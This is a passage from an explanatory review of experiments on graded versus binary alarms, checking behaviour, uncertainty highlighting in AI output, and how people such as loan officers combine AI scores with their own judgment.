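The chemical plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoids several of these difficulties. The levels differed only in likelihood, and each of the 44 students used just one of the three alarms. After a practice block, the experimenters told everyone the true PPVs.

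The students with the binary alarm answered 38 of its 68 alerts, a clear cry-wolf effect. Those with three levels answered all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with four levels answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. The groups differed in which alerts they answered, but not reliably in their total number of responses or their performance on the arithmetic task.

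Needless repairs fell with both graded alarms, but misses, the more dangerous error, did not fall by a statistically reliable amount. Errors per 100 containers can be estimated from the response counts and compared with the ideal overseer's. The estimates assume that nobody repaired a container after a green light, and each figure is rounded separately.

| Alarm | Needless repairs | Missed faults | All errors | Ideal overseer's errors | Joint d′ |
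|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 22 | 14 | 36 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Three levels | 11 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Four levels | 9 | 10 | 19 | 18 | 1.6 |

The joint d′ in the last column is for the student and the alarm together. The students had no other evidence, so they could not improve on the alarm's own d′ of 1.7 and could only lower it by responding inconsistently. With the binary alarm, they lowered it by about two thirds. Ignoring 30 of 68 identical alerts more or less at random is like adding noise to the alarm.

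The fourth level would not help an ideal overseer, but it removed about four of the students' errors, and their response rates explain why. The three-level alarm's warnings had a PPV of 29%, close to the point where mixed responding does the most damage, and the students answered nearly a quarter of them when they should have answered none. The four-level alarm replaced these warnings with yellow ones at 18%, which the students almost always ignored, and amber ones at 50%. The students were hardly more consistent about amber warnings than they had been about the old ones, but at 50% it makes no difference how many a person answers.

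The benefit is real, but it may not depend on having four levels. The students seem to have treated the four levels as two, making repairs on red and amber but not on yellow or green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the middle threshold produced the benefit. If they were right, a binary alarm with only that threshold should work just as well.

### One higher threshold

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested whether people respond better to graded alerts than to binary ones. They cite a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff that gave some reason to doubt that more levels are always better. People sorted shapes into friends and foes with either a binary aid or one with four, six or eight levels. They did better with four or eight levels than with two, but none of the graded aids was reliably better than another. Shurtleff did not include a binary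 aid with a different threshold.

Zirk and colleagues recruited 60 students and lost one to missing data. They reused the plant and the three alarms, and added a fourth group that got the binary alarm with its threshold moved to between yellow and amber. This alarm sounds half as often as the usual binary alarm and has a PPV of 69% instead of 43%, but it misses about 7 of the 30 faults instead of one.

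Because the scores varied much more in some groups than in others, the analysis compared the groups' average ranks. It ranked all 59 students from fewest misses to most, and separately from lowest joint d′ to highest.

| Alarm | Average rank for misses (low is good) | Average rank for joint d′ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Three levels | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Four levels | 31.6 | 31.8 |
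| Binary, higher threshold | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The binary alarm with the higher threshold ranked first on both measures, significantly ahead of each of the other alarms. The 15 students who used it had an average rank of 51.6 for d′, close to the maximum of 52 they would have reached by taking all 15 top places. The four-level alarm was significantly better than the low-threshold binary alarm for d′. The three-level alarm was not, which conflicts with the 2014 result, and the difference between three and four levels was not significant either. Group differences in needless repairs just missed significance, and arithmetic scores were similar in every group.

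The students' strategies account for the ranking. Everyone with the higher-threshold alarm repaired containers when it sounded and left them alone when it didn't, so they all reproduced its misses and false alarms and matched its d′. Most students with the low-threshold alarm answered some alerts and ignored others. With three levels, most answered nearly all the alarms but responded inconsistently to the warnings. Of the 14 students with four levels, 10 treated yellow the same as silence and half answered almost every amber warning, so many of them ended up with the same two-way rule that the simpler alarm would have given them. The others did not, which is presumably why the four-level group fell behind.

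The alarm built to miss seven of the 30 faults left fewer faults unrepaired than the one built to miss one, because a fault also goes unrepaired when the operator ignores the alert. The low-threshold alarm flags 29 faults, but an operator who responds to only a share of its alerts repairs only that share of the 29. Always responding to the other alarm leads to 23 repairs. To match that, an operator using the low-threshold alarm would have to respond to 79% of its alerts, and would also make about 31 needless repairs. The students in the 2014 experiment responded to 56%. Wiczorek and colleagues mention an earlier study with the same task in which the rate was about 70%, which is still below 79%.

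The alarm with the higher threshold also missed few enough faults that people could still trust its green light, which was right for 59 of 66 containers (89%). That is within the range where all of the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues completely trusted the absence of an alarm. A much higher threshold might have missed too many faults to keep that trust.

This result also affects how to interpret the 2005 engine alarm experiment. If Bustamante and Bliss had used a binary alarm that sounded only for the 16 "DANGER" cases, and their students had still responded to 96% of them, the students would have caught about 13 of the 18 malfunctions by opening the status screen about 15 times. With the likelihood alarm, they caught about 14 by opening it 37 times. The low alert level therefore helped them catch roughly one more malfunction but added some 20 interruptions, and whether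 that is worthwhile depends on how serious a malfunction in the engine would be.

### Would anyone install it?

Zirk and colleagues do not expect many designers to raise alarm thresholds. Doing so means knowingly building an alarm that misses more, which goes against the fail-safe tradition in engineering, and a manufacturer could be held responsible for an accident that the alarm missed. One exception they consider is medicine, where many critical conditions develop gradually, so a higher threshold may only delay the alarm. Operators could also set the threshold themselves, though few researchers have studied how well that works.

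For most other settings they recommend four levels as a compromise. The lowest threshold stays where the designer wants it, so the system still reports nearly every problem in some form, but operators behave more as they would with a higher threshold. This may meet the designer's aim better than it protects the plant, because about 6 of the 30 faults were among the yellow warnings, which most of the students ignored. In a plant, the result for those faults would be much the same as if the alarm had been silent, except that the log would show that the operator received a warning and didn't act on it.

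A better reason to keep the extra levels is that they suit operators with different losses. These experiments could not show that advantage because they charged every participant the same penalty for a missed fault and a needless repair. The participants were all students, in sessions of about two hours, and a wrong decision cost them around five cents. The experimenters also told them the PPV of every level. Operators who have to learn the PPVs from rare events over months may use the levels less well, or may settle less readily on following a binary alarm.

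The base rate of 30% is probably the most important limitation. If only 3% of the containers were faulty, the PPV of the higher-threshold alarm would fall from 69% to about 13%, low enough for many people to start ignoring it, and even a red alert would be correct only a third of the time. A designer could restore the PPV to 69% by raising the threshold again, but with a d′ of 1.7 the alarm would then catch only about one fault in ten. Bustamante and Bliss's engine alarm had a PPV of 88% at a base rate of 1% and still caught 14 of 18 malfunctions, but its d′ was about 4. With a weaker detector and rare problems, no single threshold produces an alarm that operators will obey and that also catches most of the problems.

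## Does grading direct people's checks to the right cases?

In the container experiments described so far, people had only the alarm to guide their decisions. When they can also check a case before deciding, a graded signal might show them which cases are worth checking.

### The chemical plant with a check button

Another experiment with the chemical plant simulation tested this on 60 people in four groups. Two groups had the low-threshold binary alarm and two had the three-level alarm, both with the same settings as before. One group of each pair also had a "check" button. It opened a picture covered in small green marks, 15 for a sound container and 16 for a faulty one, so people could tell whether the container was faulty by counting them. Checking took time away from the arithmetic task, which earned 1.5 points per correct answer.

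Without the button, people repaired containers after 70% of the binary alerts, 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, much as in the experiments without checks. With the button, they responded as follows:

| Signal | Alerts per 100 containers | PPV | Checked | Repaired without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alert | 68 | 43% | 92% | 1% |
| Warning | 52 | 29% | 92% | 1% |
| Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 37% | 63% |

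People clearly used the alarm level to decide what to check. The total number of checks fell less than you would expect from these percentages, from about 63 per 100 containers with the binary alarm to about 54 with three levels. Someone who checked every warning and no red alarm would have made 52 checks per 100.

Both groups with the button made far fewer errors than the groups without it. The graded alarm led to fewer errors only when people could not check. With the button, the two groups made equally few errors because both checked nearly all the doubtful cases and a check always revealed the truth. Grading still saved effort, as users of the graded alarm completed more orders in the arithmetic task.

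Bustamante had found a related pattern in 2008. Extra information about the engine helped users of a binary alarm respond better, but it did not help users of a graded alarm. His check was weaker, since it left at least 12% uncertainty, and a red alarm with a PPV of 88% left no more than that on its own. Grading and checking are therefore substitutes to some extent, in that someone who has one gains less from the other.

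The evidence that graded alarms save effort is weaker than the evidence that they change how people check. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) reports two follow-up studies that varied the mix of alert levels and the cost of a check. The mix made no difference to performance, and the graded alarm had no advantage over the binary one when checks cost more. An ideal overseer would benefit more from the graded alarm as the cost of a check rose. In the container example, the three-level alarm saves the equivalent of about one error per 100 containers over the low-threshold binary alarm when a check costs 0.2 of an error, and about ten when it costs 0.4. Either people do not adjust their checking as they should when its cost rises, or the original gain was smaller than it looked.

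### What makes people check

People's checking of binary alarms helps to explain the pattern. After the experiment without checks described earlier, Manzey and colleagues ran three more with a check button, bringing the total to 256 participants. Each group again had an alarm with a PPV between 10% and 90%. In one experiment, a check took about 8 seconds. In another it took about 14, because people had to inspect pressure as well as temperature. The last experiment kept the short check but gave people a third task, exchanging coolant. The most common response to an alarm was:

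| PPV of the alarm | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Check | Check | Repair |
| 90% | Repair | Repair | Repair |

The researchers had expected people to check most when 50% of alarms were true, because an alarm then leaves the most doubt, and least when 10% or 90% were true. This pattern held only between 50% and 90%. People kept checking alarms that were false nine times out of ten, even when a check took nearly twice as long. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the experiment with the longer check, only 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The effect returned when people had a third task to do, and 3 of the 12 people with the least reliable alarm then ignored at least nine alarms in ten.

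Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but how wasteful it was depends on how much other work each check displaced. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so preventing an error was worth four. People with a PPV of 50% or less who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per 100 containers than similar groups without the button. If they made about 55 checks, each one lost them a quarter of an order, or 0.4 points. By the checking rule given earlier, a check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%, so checking the least reliable alarms roughly broke even. But 8 seconds was enough time to complete about three quarters of an order. If people would otherwise have spent all of that time on orders, each check lost them about 1.2 points and was worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 29%, so the least reliable alarms would not have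 been worth checking.

The difference between 10% and 90% is harder to justify. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 10% is as likely to be a mistake as obeying one with a PPV of 90%, and the penalties were equal. Yet people accepted the risk of a needless repair and checked to avoid missing a fault. They may have assumed that a missed fault was worse, as it would be in a real chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a general bias towards action, in which a mistake made by following an aid feels more excusable than one made by ignoring it.

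Because of this habit, people made better decisions after less reliable alarms. With the 8-second check, they made the right decision after 98% of the alarms with a PPV of 10%, but after only 87% of those with a PPV of 90%. If they had obeyed all of the more reliable alarms, they would have been right 90% of the time.

People seem to treat each level of a graded alarm much as they treat a binary alarm with the same positive predictive value (PPV). They almost always checked warnings with a PPV of 29% and obeyed most red alarms with a PPV of 88%. If this pattern holds, a designer can roughly predict which levels people will check from each level's PPV and the overseer's workload. For example, people would often check low-level alarms that are nearly always false on a quiet shift, but rarely on a busy one.

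### The unchecked top level

When people shift their checks to doubtful cases, they check the cases that look certain less often. In the experiment with 60 people, 2 of the 16 red alarms were false, and people followed 63% of red alarms without checking. That comes to about one needless repair per 100 containers, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of ten fewer checks.

Leaving top-level alarms unchecked leads to more needless repairs if that level becomes less accurate. At a base rate of 3%, where only about a third of red alarms are true, someone who kept the same habits would make about two needless repairs for every useful one among the unchecked alarms. People who never check the top level may not discover this, because they only learn from the cases they check. Checking 37% of red alarms, or about 6 per 100 containers, therefore had some use. At a PPV of 88%, fewer than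 one of these 6 would be false on average, but if the PPV fell to 50%, about three would be. An overseer who checks a few top-level alerts at random can notice such a change without checking all of them.

Selective checking can also distort a person's view of the whole system. When people could check, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly over the session, while trust in the graded alarm fell but remained higher overall. One likely reason is that users of the graded alarm checked mainly warnings. By the rates above, about 65% of the alerts they checked were false, compared with 57% for users of the binary alarm, even though both alarms were equally accurate.

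For AI answers, the top level is the highest stated confidence, and a false alarm at that level is a confident mistake. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It marks 700 as "high confidence", of which 97% are right, and 300 as "low confidence", of which 70% are right. A reviewer who checks only the low-confidence answers can find 90 of the 111 errors with 300 checks but will miss the other 21. Finding those would take another 700 checks, or about 33 per error. That would be too much work to catch a spelling mistake, but perhaps not to catch a wrong drug dose.

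### Uncertain passages in AI-written text and code

An AI answer often contains both right and wrong claims, so a reader can't tell which part to check from one confidence figure for the whole answer. Designers have tried colouring the doubtful words instead. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a design example illustrated with an image from February 2024, recommends marking tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model gave a low probability. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

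A word can be improbable without being false, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting with programmers who used AI code completions. Highlighting tokens with a low generation probability gave no benefit over unmarked code, but highlighting tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits.

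*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on whether showing an AI's uncertainty changes what people verify. The 192 participants received eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded red according to how improbable they were. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web. The figures below are averages per 100 answers of each kind, except in the last column.

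| Uncertainty shown for | Searches, AI right | Searches, AI wrong | Link clicks, AI right | Link clicks, AI wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 33 | 39 | 85 | 47% |
| Whole answer | 22 | 33 | 48 | 67 | 56% |
| Each step | 15 | 32 | 20 | 37 | 51% |
| Single words | 35 | 37 | 38 | 61 | 58% |

Scores for each step greatly reduced people's searching when the AI was right and changed it little when the AI was wrong, as a good signal should. But people also clicked fewer than half as many links when the AI was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a kind of verification and used it in place of outside sources. One participant had not verified anything because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

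Shading single words did not reliably change how much people checked, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. With only 48 people in each group, the figures in individual table cells are rough, but they give no sign that any of the marks helped people reject wrong answers.

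Part of the reason may be that these checks were much weaker than the one in the chemical plant. One participant who reported verifying answers carefully by web search and feeling very confident in them was right only half the time. The uncertainty scores were also uncalibrated and came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The experiment does show that adding detail to an uncertainty display can make people less careful, but it cannot show that words are a worse unit than steps, because the three displays differed in scoring method as well as unit of text.

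Better-organized marks can direct checks more precisely. In a small experiment, 18 people aged 18 to 26 reviewed two AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, and had to make exactly five checks on each. In one text, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. The other came with a ranked list of smaller doubtful passages, each with a possible problem and a suggested way to check it. People used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on passages without an error when they had the labels, and 0.13 when they had the ranked list. They also took less time with the list, 22 minutes instead of 29.

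Even when people checked the right passage, they did not always judge it correctly. They judged 73% of the checked passages correctly with the list and 63% with the labels, but the difference was not significant. Nobody checked a text without any marks, so the experiment did not measure how much the sentence labels helped. It is also unclear whether the list improved on the labels mainly because of its ranking, its smaller passages or its explanations. Several people said that the labels flagged too many sentences and that they had to work out for themselves where to start.

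Readers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether marks help. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 people several ways of displaying how factual an AI answer was. People preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase by its score, and said it made the answer easier to check than plain text. These ratings don't show whether people found more errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether answers were right when colour marked the facts supporting them. The students correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make people believe an answer. Those highlights marked supporting facts rather than doubtful ones, but the result suggests that colour can make a text look more carefully examined than it is.

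### Errors without a mark

The ranked list helped people choose better checks, partly by narrowing what they read. Six of the 18 participants worried that it broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. The results include the number of checks people made on sound passages, but not the number of errors they overlooked in unmarked text. Without the second number, a display that helps readers find a few errors but distracts them from the rest could look like a success.

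How much this matters depends on the quality of the marks. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on that reads a language model's internal states and scores each claim in its answer. It achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 on the paper's own benchmark. Suppose that 10 of the 100 claims in a document are wrong and the system marks 19 claims. With an AUROC of 0.92, or a d′ of about 2, the marked claims would include about 8 of the 10 errors, compared with only about 3 at an AUROC of 0.64.

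Suppose too that the reader catches 30% of errors by ordinary reading, and that a check always settles whether a marked claim is wrong. The number of errors found is then:

| Marks | Checks the marked claims and reads the rest as usual | Checks the marked claims and skips the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| AUROC 0.64 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| AUROC 0.92 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

A reader who skips the unmarked cases loses little if the marks are good, but loses nearly all of the benefit if they are weak, even though the 19 checks took extra time.

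The assumed 30% is not unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors, and a similar share of the omissions. Omissions are particularly hard to highlight, because a missing warning about a side effect leaves no words to colour. A reader who looks only at coloured passages will miss the gap, so a display would have to flag it separately.

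Graded signals may also miss confident errors. Zhang and colleagues trained their system on labels that measure how often a claim lacks support in the model's other answers to the same prompt. If a model gives the wrong date once and the right one in its other answers, the disagreement exposes the error. If it gives the same wrong date every time, the answers agree and the claim looks safe. A high AUROC against these labels means that the system predicts disagreement well, but it doesn't show that the system will catch mistakes the model makes consistently. Readers most need to be warned about those mistakes, because nothing in the text looks uncertain.

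## Can people combine a graded signal with their own judgment?

In the chemical plant experiments, people had either no evidence except the alarm or access to a conclusive check. A loan officer or a radiologist also has their own opinion of the case and must combine it with the system's output. An ideal overseer in this position would achieve a d′ 4% to 9% higher with the system's full evidence than with a binary verdict based on a well-placed threshold. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether real people get any of that gain. In one series, adding a confidence value made no difference. In another, people did better with a graded signal, and in a study of loan officers they did best with a plain yes or no.

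### A confidence value that people ignored

Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the more common colour made up only about 52% of the dots. Before some of the images, a simulated aid gave a verdict, which was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). In one experiment the aid gave only the verdict. In two others it added a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants were told that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. After practice, the 36 people included in each experiment's analysis judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without it, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

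People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid. The aid raised their d′ by 0.55 when it gave only a verdict, and by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments where it added the number.

To judge how well people combined the two sources, Bartlett and McCarley calculated what seven strategies would have achieved. A person with the average results from the first experiment recognizes 82% of the orange images and wrongly calls 14% of the blue ones orange, which gives a d′ of 2.0. The aid's rates are 93.3% and 6.7%, for a d′ of 3. If the person tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the team's hit rate is the average of 82% and 93.3%, or 87.7%, and its false alarm rate is the average of 14% and 6.7%, or 10.3%. The team's d′ is then 2.42, well below the aid's.

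The middle column of the table below shows the result of applying each strategy to this average person. The last column shows how far the strategy's predictions were above or below the real results, averaged over the participants in all three experiments.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus real d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting: average both sources' evidence, weighted by d′ | 3.61 | +1.00 |
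| Equal weighting: average them with equal weights | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Ideal threshold shift: adjust one's own threshold correctly after each binary verdict | 3.27 | +0.69 |
| Either one: answer "orange" if the person or the aid thinks so | 3.11 | +0.46 |
| Best decides: always follow the more accurate of the two | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching: follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | +0.11 |
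| Coin flip: follow the aid in half of disagreements | 2.42 | −0.27 |

People did about as badly as if they had settled disagreements at random, and their performance fell between that of the two strategies that do so. They were probably not using either strategy, since their answers after each verdict did not fit any of the seven strategies.

The experiments cannot rule out a small benefit from the number. The gain was 0.55 with the binary aid and 0.48 with the number, a difference of 0.07 in favour of the binary aid (95% interval from 0.27 in favour of the number to 0.41 against it). Perfect use of the number would have added about 0.3, so people probably did not get the whole benefit.

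People could have gained from taking the strength of the aid's verdicts into account. The aid was designed so that a verdict of strength x had a 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3x)) chance of being right. This is 65% at a strength of 0.2, 82% at 0.5, 95% at 1 and over 99% at 2.14. Only 14% of the verdicts had a strength below 0.5, but they included about two thirds of the aid's errors. Bartlett and McCarley point out that people could simply have followed the aid when the strength was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. With a cutoff of 0.5, the average person would have been right about 95.5% of the time, close to the 96.4% that optimal weighting would give.

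Distrust of the aid doesn't explain the result either. If the average person had given the aid's evidence only half the weight it deserved, but had used the number consistently, the team's d′ would still have been 3.4, higher than anyone could reach with the binary verdict alone. It seems more likely that most people ignored the number. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people did this to avoid the effort of reading it and keeping it in mind while they looked at the image.

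*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) used the same task to test whether a better format would help, since a raw strength of 2.14 means little to someone who has never seen the scale. Alongside its verdict, the aid gave a raw value, a likelihood ratio (how many times better the evidence fits one colour than the other), a confidence rating, or a statement of confidence in words, with or without a graphic. People did about equally well with all of these formats, and again far less well than they could have.

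### Shifts that are too small

Even if people ignored the number, they had to decide how much weight to give the verdict. Bartlett and McCarley estimated how far people moved their own threshold after each verdict. The ideal shift was about 1.19 standard deviations, towards orange after "Orange" and towards blue after "Blue". People moved it in the right direction, but by only 0.54 and 0.60. With shifts of this size, the average person would get about 92% of answers correct, compared with 95% with the ideal shifts.

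A different explanation fitted the data equally well. People may have kept the same threshold but deferred to the aid in some of their disagreements with it. The share could range from none to all, depending on the person. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the two explanations in experiments where people made judgments from numerical readings. A mixture fitted best, in which people shifted their threshold too little on some trials and accepted the aid's verdict on others.

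Someone who shifts too little toward the aid's verdict overrules too many correct verdicts, while someone who defers completely ignores their own evidence, even when it is strong. A graded signal could in principle help with both problems by showing when the aid deserves more or less weight, but only if people look at it.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people working with an aid that gave its certainty. So people's difficulty with the aid is not simply that they are bad at combining opinions.

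### A colour beside each object

People made better use of graded information in three experiments on visual search. Each display had six patches of coloured dots in a circle. In half of the displays, one patch was a target, with slightly redder dots. A simulated aid had its own signal about each patch, which was independent of the dots and equally informative (both had a d′ of 2.5). The binary version of the aid drew a grey ring around every patch whose signal was above a threshold, which marked 90% of the targets and 10% of the other patches. The graded version drew a ring around all six patches and coloured each ring on a scale from grey, for an unlikely target, to turquoise, for a likely one. People chose the patch that looked most like a target and rated how sure they were on a six-point scale, and the researchers calculated an AUROC from the ratings.

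In the first experiment, with 15 people, the AUROC was reliably higher with the graded rings than with the binary ones, and people took no longer to answer.

The binary rings were less helpful than the rates of 90% and 10% suggest, because each display gave the aid several chances to raise a false alarm. In about 37% of the displays with a target, the aid ringed both the target and at least one other patch. It also ringed at least one patch in about 47% of the displays without a target. With different colours instead of identical rings, people can see which of two marked patches is the better candidate.

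The second experiment compared the graded aid with two binary aids, testing 12 people at a base rate of 50% and again at 10%. The lenient binary aid marked 95% of the targets and 20% of the other patches, and the strict one marked 80% and 5%. The graded aid was reliably better than the lenient aid, but its advantage over the strict one could have been due to chance. The two binary aids did not differ reliably. At the lower base rate, people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms, whichever aid they had, and the comparison between graded and binary aids was much the same. A base rate of 10% is still far higher than in breast cancer screening, where about one woman in 200 has cancer.

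The third experiment tested which part of the scale was useful. It replaced the rings with coloured asterisks and added a fourth condition, in which the aid graded only the patches that the binary aid would have marked and left the others white. The 15 participants did reliably better with both graded versions than with the binary marks. Grading all six patches improved AUROC by only about 1% more, which was not statistically reliable. Most of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing among the patches that the aid had flagged. A designer could get that benefit by grading the colour of existing marks on an X-ray, without adding faint marks elsewhere.

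### Loan officers do better with less

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found the opposite in a study of 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The participants read simplified versions of real loan applications and decided whether to approve each one. They earned ten cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not. Each participant made ten decisions in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI, and in another they saw an AI system's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay. In the other three, they saw only whether the estimate was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70.

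| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Yes or no, cut at 30% | 69% |
| Yes or no, cut at 50% | 74% |
| Yes or no, cut at 70% | 67% |
| The exact score | 70% |

The specialists' accuracy with the 50% cut was 4 percentage points higher than with the exact score and 6 points higher than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster with the cut than with the score, taking roughly 43 seconds per application. The exact score's advantage over no AI was small enough to be due to chance. For comparison, approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time.

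An ideal overseer would have done at least as well with the exact score as with the 50% signal. The specialists did worse with the exact score, which Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute to how people weigh the AI's evidence against their own.

Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and averages this figure with the AI's. If the AI's score is 55%, the officer arrives at 45% and refuses the loan, even though the AI's better-informed estimate is just above the 50% needed for approval. Now suppose the officer sees only that the score is above 50%, and so uses the average score in that range, 80%. The officer's estimate rises to 57.5%, and the officer approves the loan. An applicant with a score of 90% would be approved with either version of the signal. Merging strong scores with weak ones therefore gives the weak ones enough influence to change the decision. Below 50%,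 merging likewise stops an overly optimistic officer from approving loans that the AI scores just under the threshold.

A yes-or-no signal needs its cutoff in the right place. With the cutoff at 70%, a "no" includes applicants with scores between 50% and 70%, most of whom would repay, so an officer who follows it refuses good loans. With the cutoff at 30%, a "yes" includes applicants with scores between 30% and 50%, most of whom would not repay. Neither signal did better than the exact score.

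Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a designer knew the officer's own opinion of the applicant, some yes-or-no signal would always beat the exact score for an officer who misweighs the evidence. The proof assumes that a higher score never makes the officer less willing to approve, and that the officer reads "above 50%" as some kind of average of the scores it covers. When the designer doesn't know the officer's opinion, as is normally the case, the best cutoff is close to the score at which someone with no other information would switch from refusing to approving, which was 50% in this study. This holds if moving the cutoff slightly would not change who follows the signal, and if those who follow it are fairly typical.

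The specialists' decisions fit this account. With the exact score, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. With the 50% threshold, they mostly followed the AI when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and overruled it when they felt more strongly. However, when Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them to choose their own threshold, many chose one above 50%, even though the 70% threshold had produced the worst results. Letting each overseer set the threshold might therefore undo the benefit.

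Withholding detail from a graded signal can't correct every bias. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that doing so can sometimes lead a biased user to the best decision with no loss in the value of the information. But this method corrects the bias least in decisions where information would be most valuable to an ideal user.

### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

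An important limitation of the loan study is that the AI had all the details the specialists saw and more. Once its score was known, their opinions added nothing to the prediction, so the best strategy was to follow the AI every time, and the 50% cutoff worked by making people follow it more often. A loan officer who had interviewed the applicant might have good reason to overrule a score of 55% but not one of 95%, and a signal showing only "above 50%" would hide the difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong planned further experiments in which people have private information of this kind.

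In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied a task where people had something to add to the AI's estimate. Participants recruited online judged whether statements were true or false. They could search the web, and they saw how likely GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, thought each statement was to be true. The judgments people made without AI were only weakly correlated with the AI's, both among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20), so people and the AI were often wrong about different statements.

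Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often people were right at each probability the AI could show. They found that merging probabilities would not make people more accurate. For example, if the AI shows 60% for half of the statements and 90% for the other half, people are right at least as often, on average, as when it shows 75% for all of them. A second round of the experiment tested this by comparing the exact probability with a three-level "stoplight" signal. People were about equally accurate with either signal, and more accurate with either than without AI.

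These people also gave the AI too little weight. When the AI gave a near-certain answer, they were right less often than it was. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to people's overconfidence in their own information, and found that they responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should. People in both studies therefore relied too much on their own opinion, but only the loan specialists did better when the AI showed less detail.

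The difference probably comes from how useful the person's own opinion was. If it adds nothing, any weight they give it is a mistake, and a coarse signal reduces the mistake by making it harder for them to overrule the AI. If it does add something, the exact probability shows them when it should count, which makes up for some of the harm from giving it too much weight. Given the stoplight result, three levels may be enough to show them this.

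### Why the dot and search tasks gave different answers

People used the graded signal in the search task but not in the dot task, and neither independence nor the size of the possible gain explains the difference. The aid's information was independent of people's own in both tasks, which made a benefit from grading possible but didn't ensure that people would get it. The possible gains were also similar. In the dot task, perfect use of the graded signal would have raised the team's d′ from 3.27 to 3.61. For a single patch in the search task, the formula from Meyer and Kuchar gives a d′ of about 3.26 with a binary aid and 3.54 with the full evidence.

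Some of the difference may come from how the aid presented its evidence. In the dot task, people saw a number for one second before the image appeared and had to remember it. In the search task, the colour stayed on the screen beside the patch it described. People in the search task also had to choose between six patches, and a colour scale makes it obvious which one the aid favours. In the dot task, people had nothing to compare the number with, so they had to work out for themselves whether 1.3 was high.

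The experiments also measured success differently. The dot and loan experiments counted correct decisions, while the search experiments calculated AUROC from people's ratings of how sure they were. AUROC rises when ratings follow the evidence more closely, even if the final yes-or-no decisions stay the same. Someone who let the colour of a ring guide their rating could therefore have improved their AUROC without making better decisions. The improved ratings would still be useful if a colleague acted on them, but not if the person had to decide alone.

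Another difference may explain why the extra detail did harm in the loan study but not in the dot task. The dot aid always gave a verdict and added a number to it, so people who ignored the number were no worse off. The loan specialists got the exact score instead of a verdict and had to interpret it. A display with both, such as "Approve (55%)", might keep the benefit of a clear recommendation, but it could also lose part of that benefit, since a specialist who reads the 55% may again feel free to overrule the recommendation. The loan study did not test such a display.

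### Where the cut lies

The position of the binary cut affects all these comparisons. The dot aid's cut was in the best place, exactly midway between the two colours, which made it hard for any graded signal to beat. If Dreyfuss and Hoong had tested only the cuts at 30% and 70%, the exact score would have been 1 to 3 points ahead, and the study would have looked like weak evidence for grading. Zirk and colleagues found much the same with alarms, where moving a single threshold helped more than adding levels.

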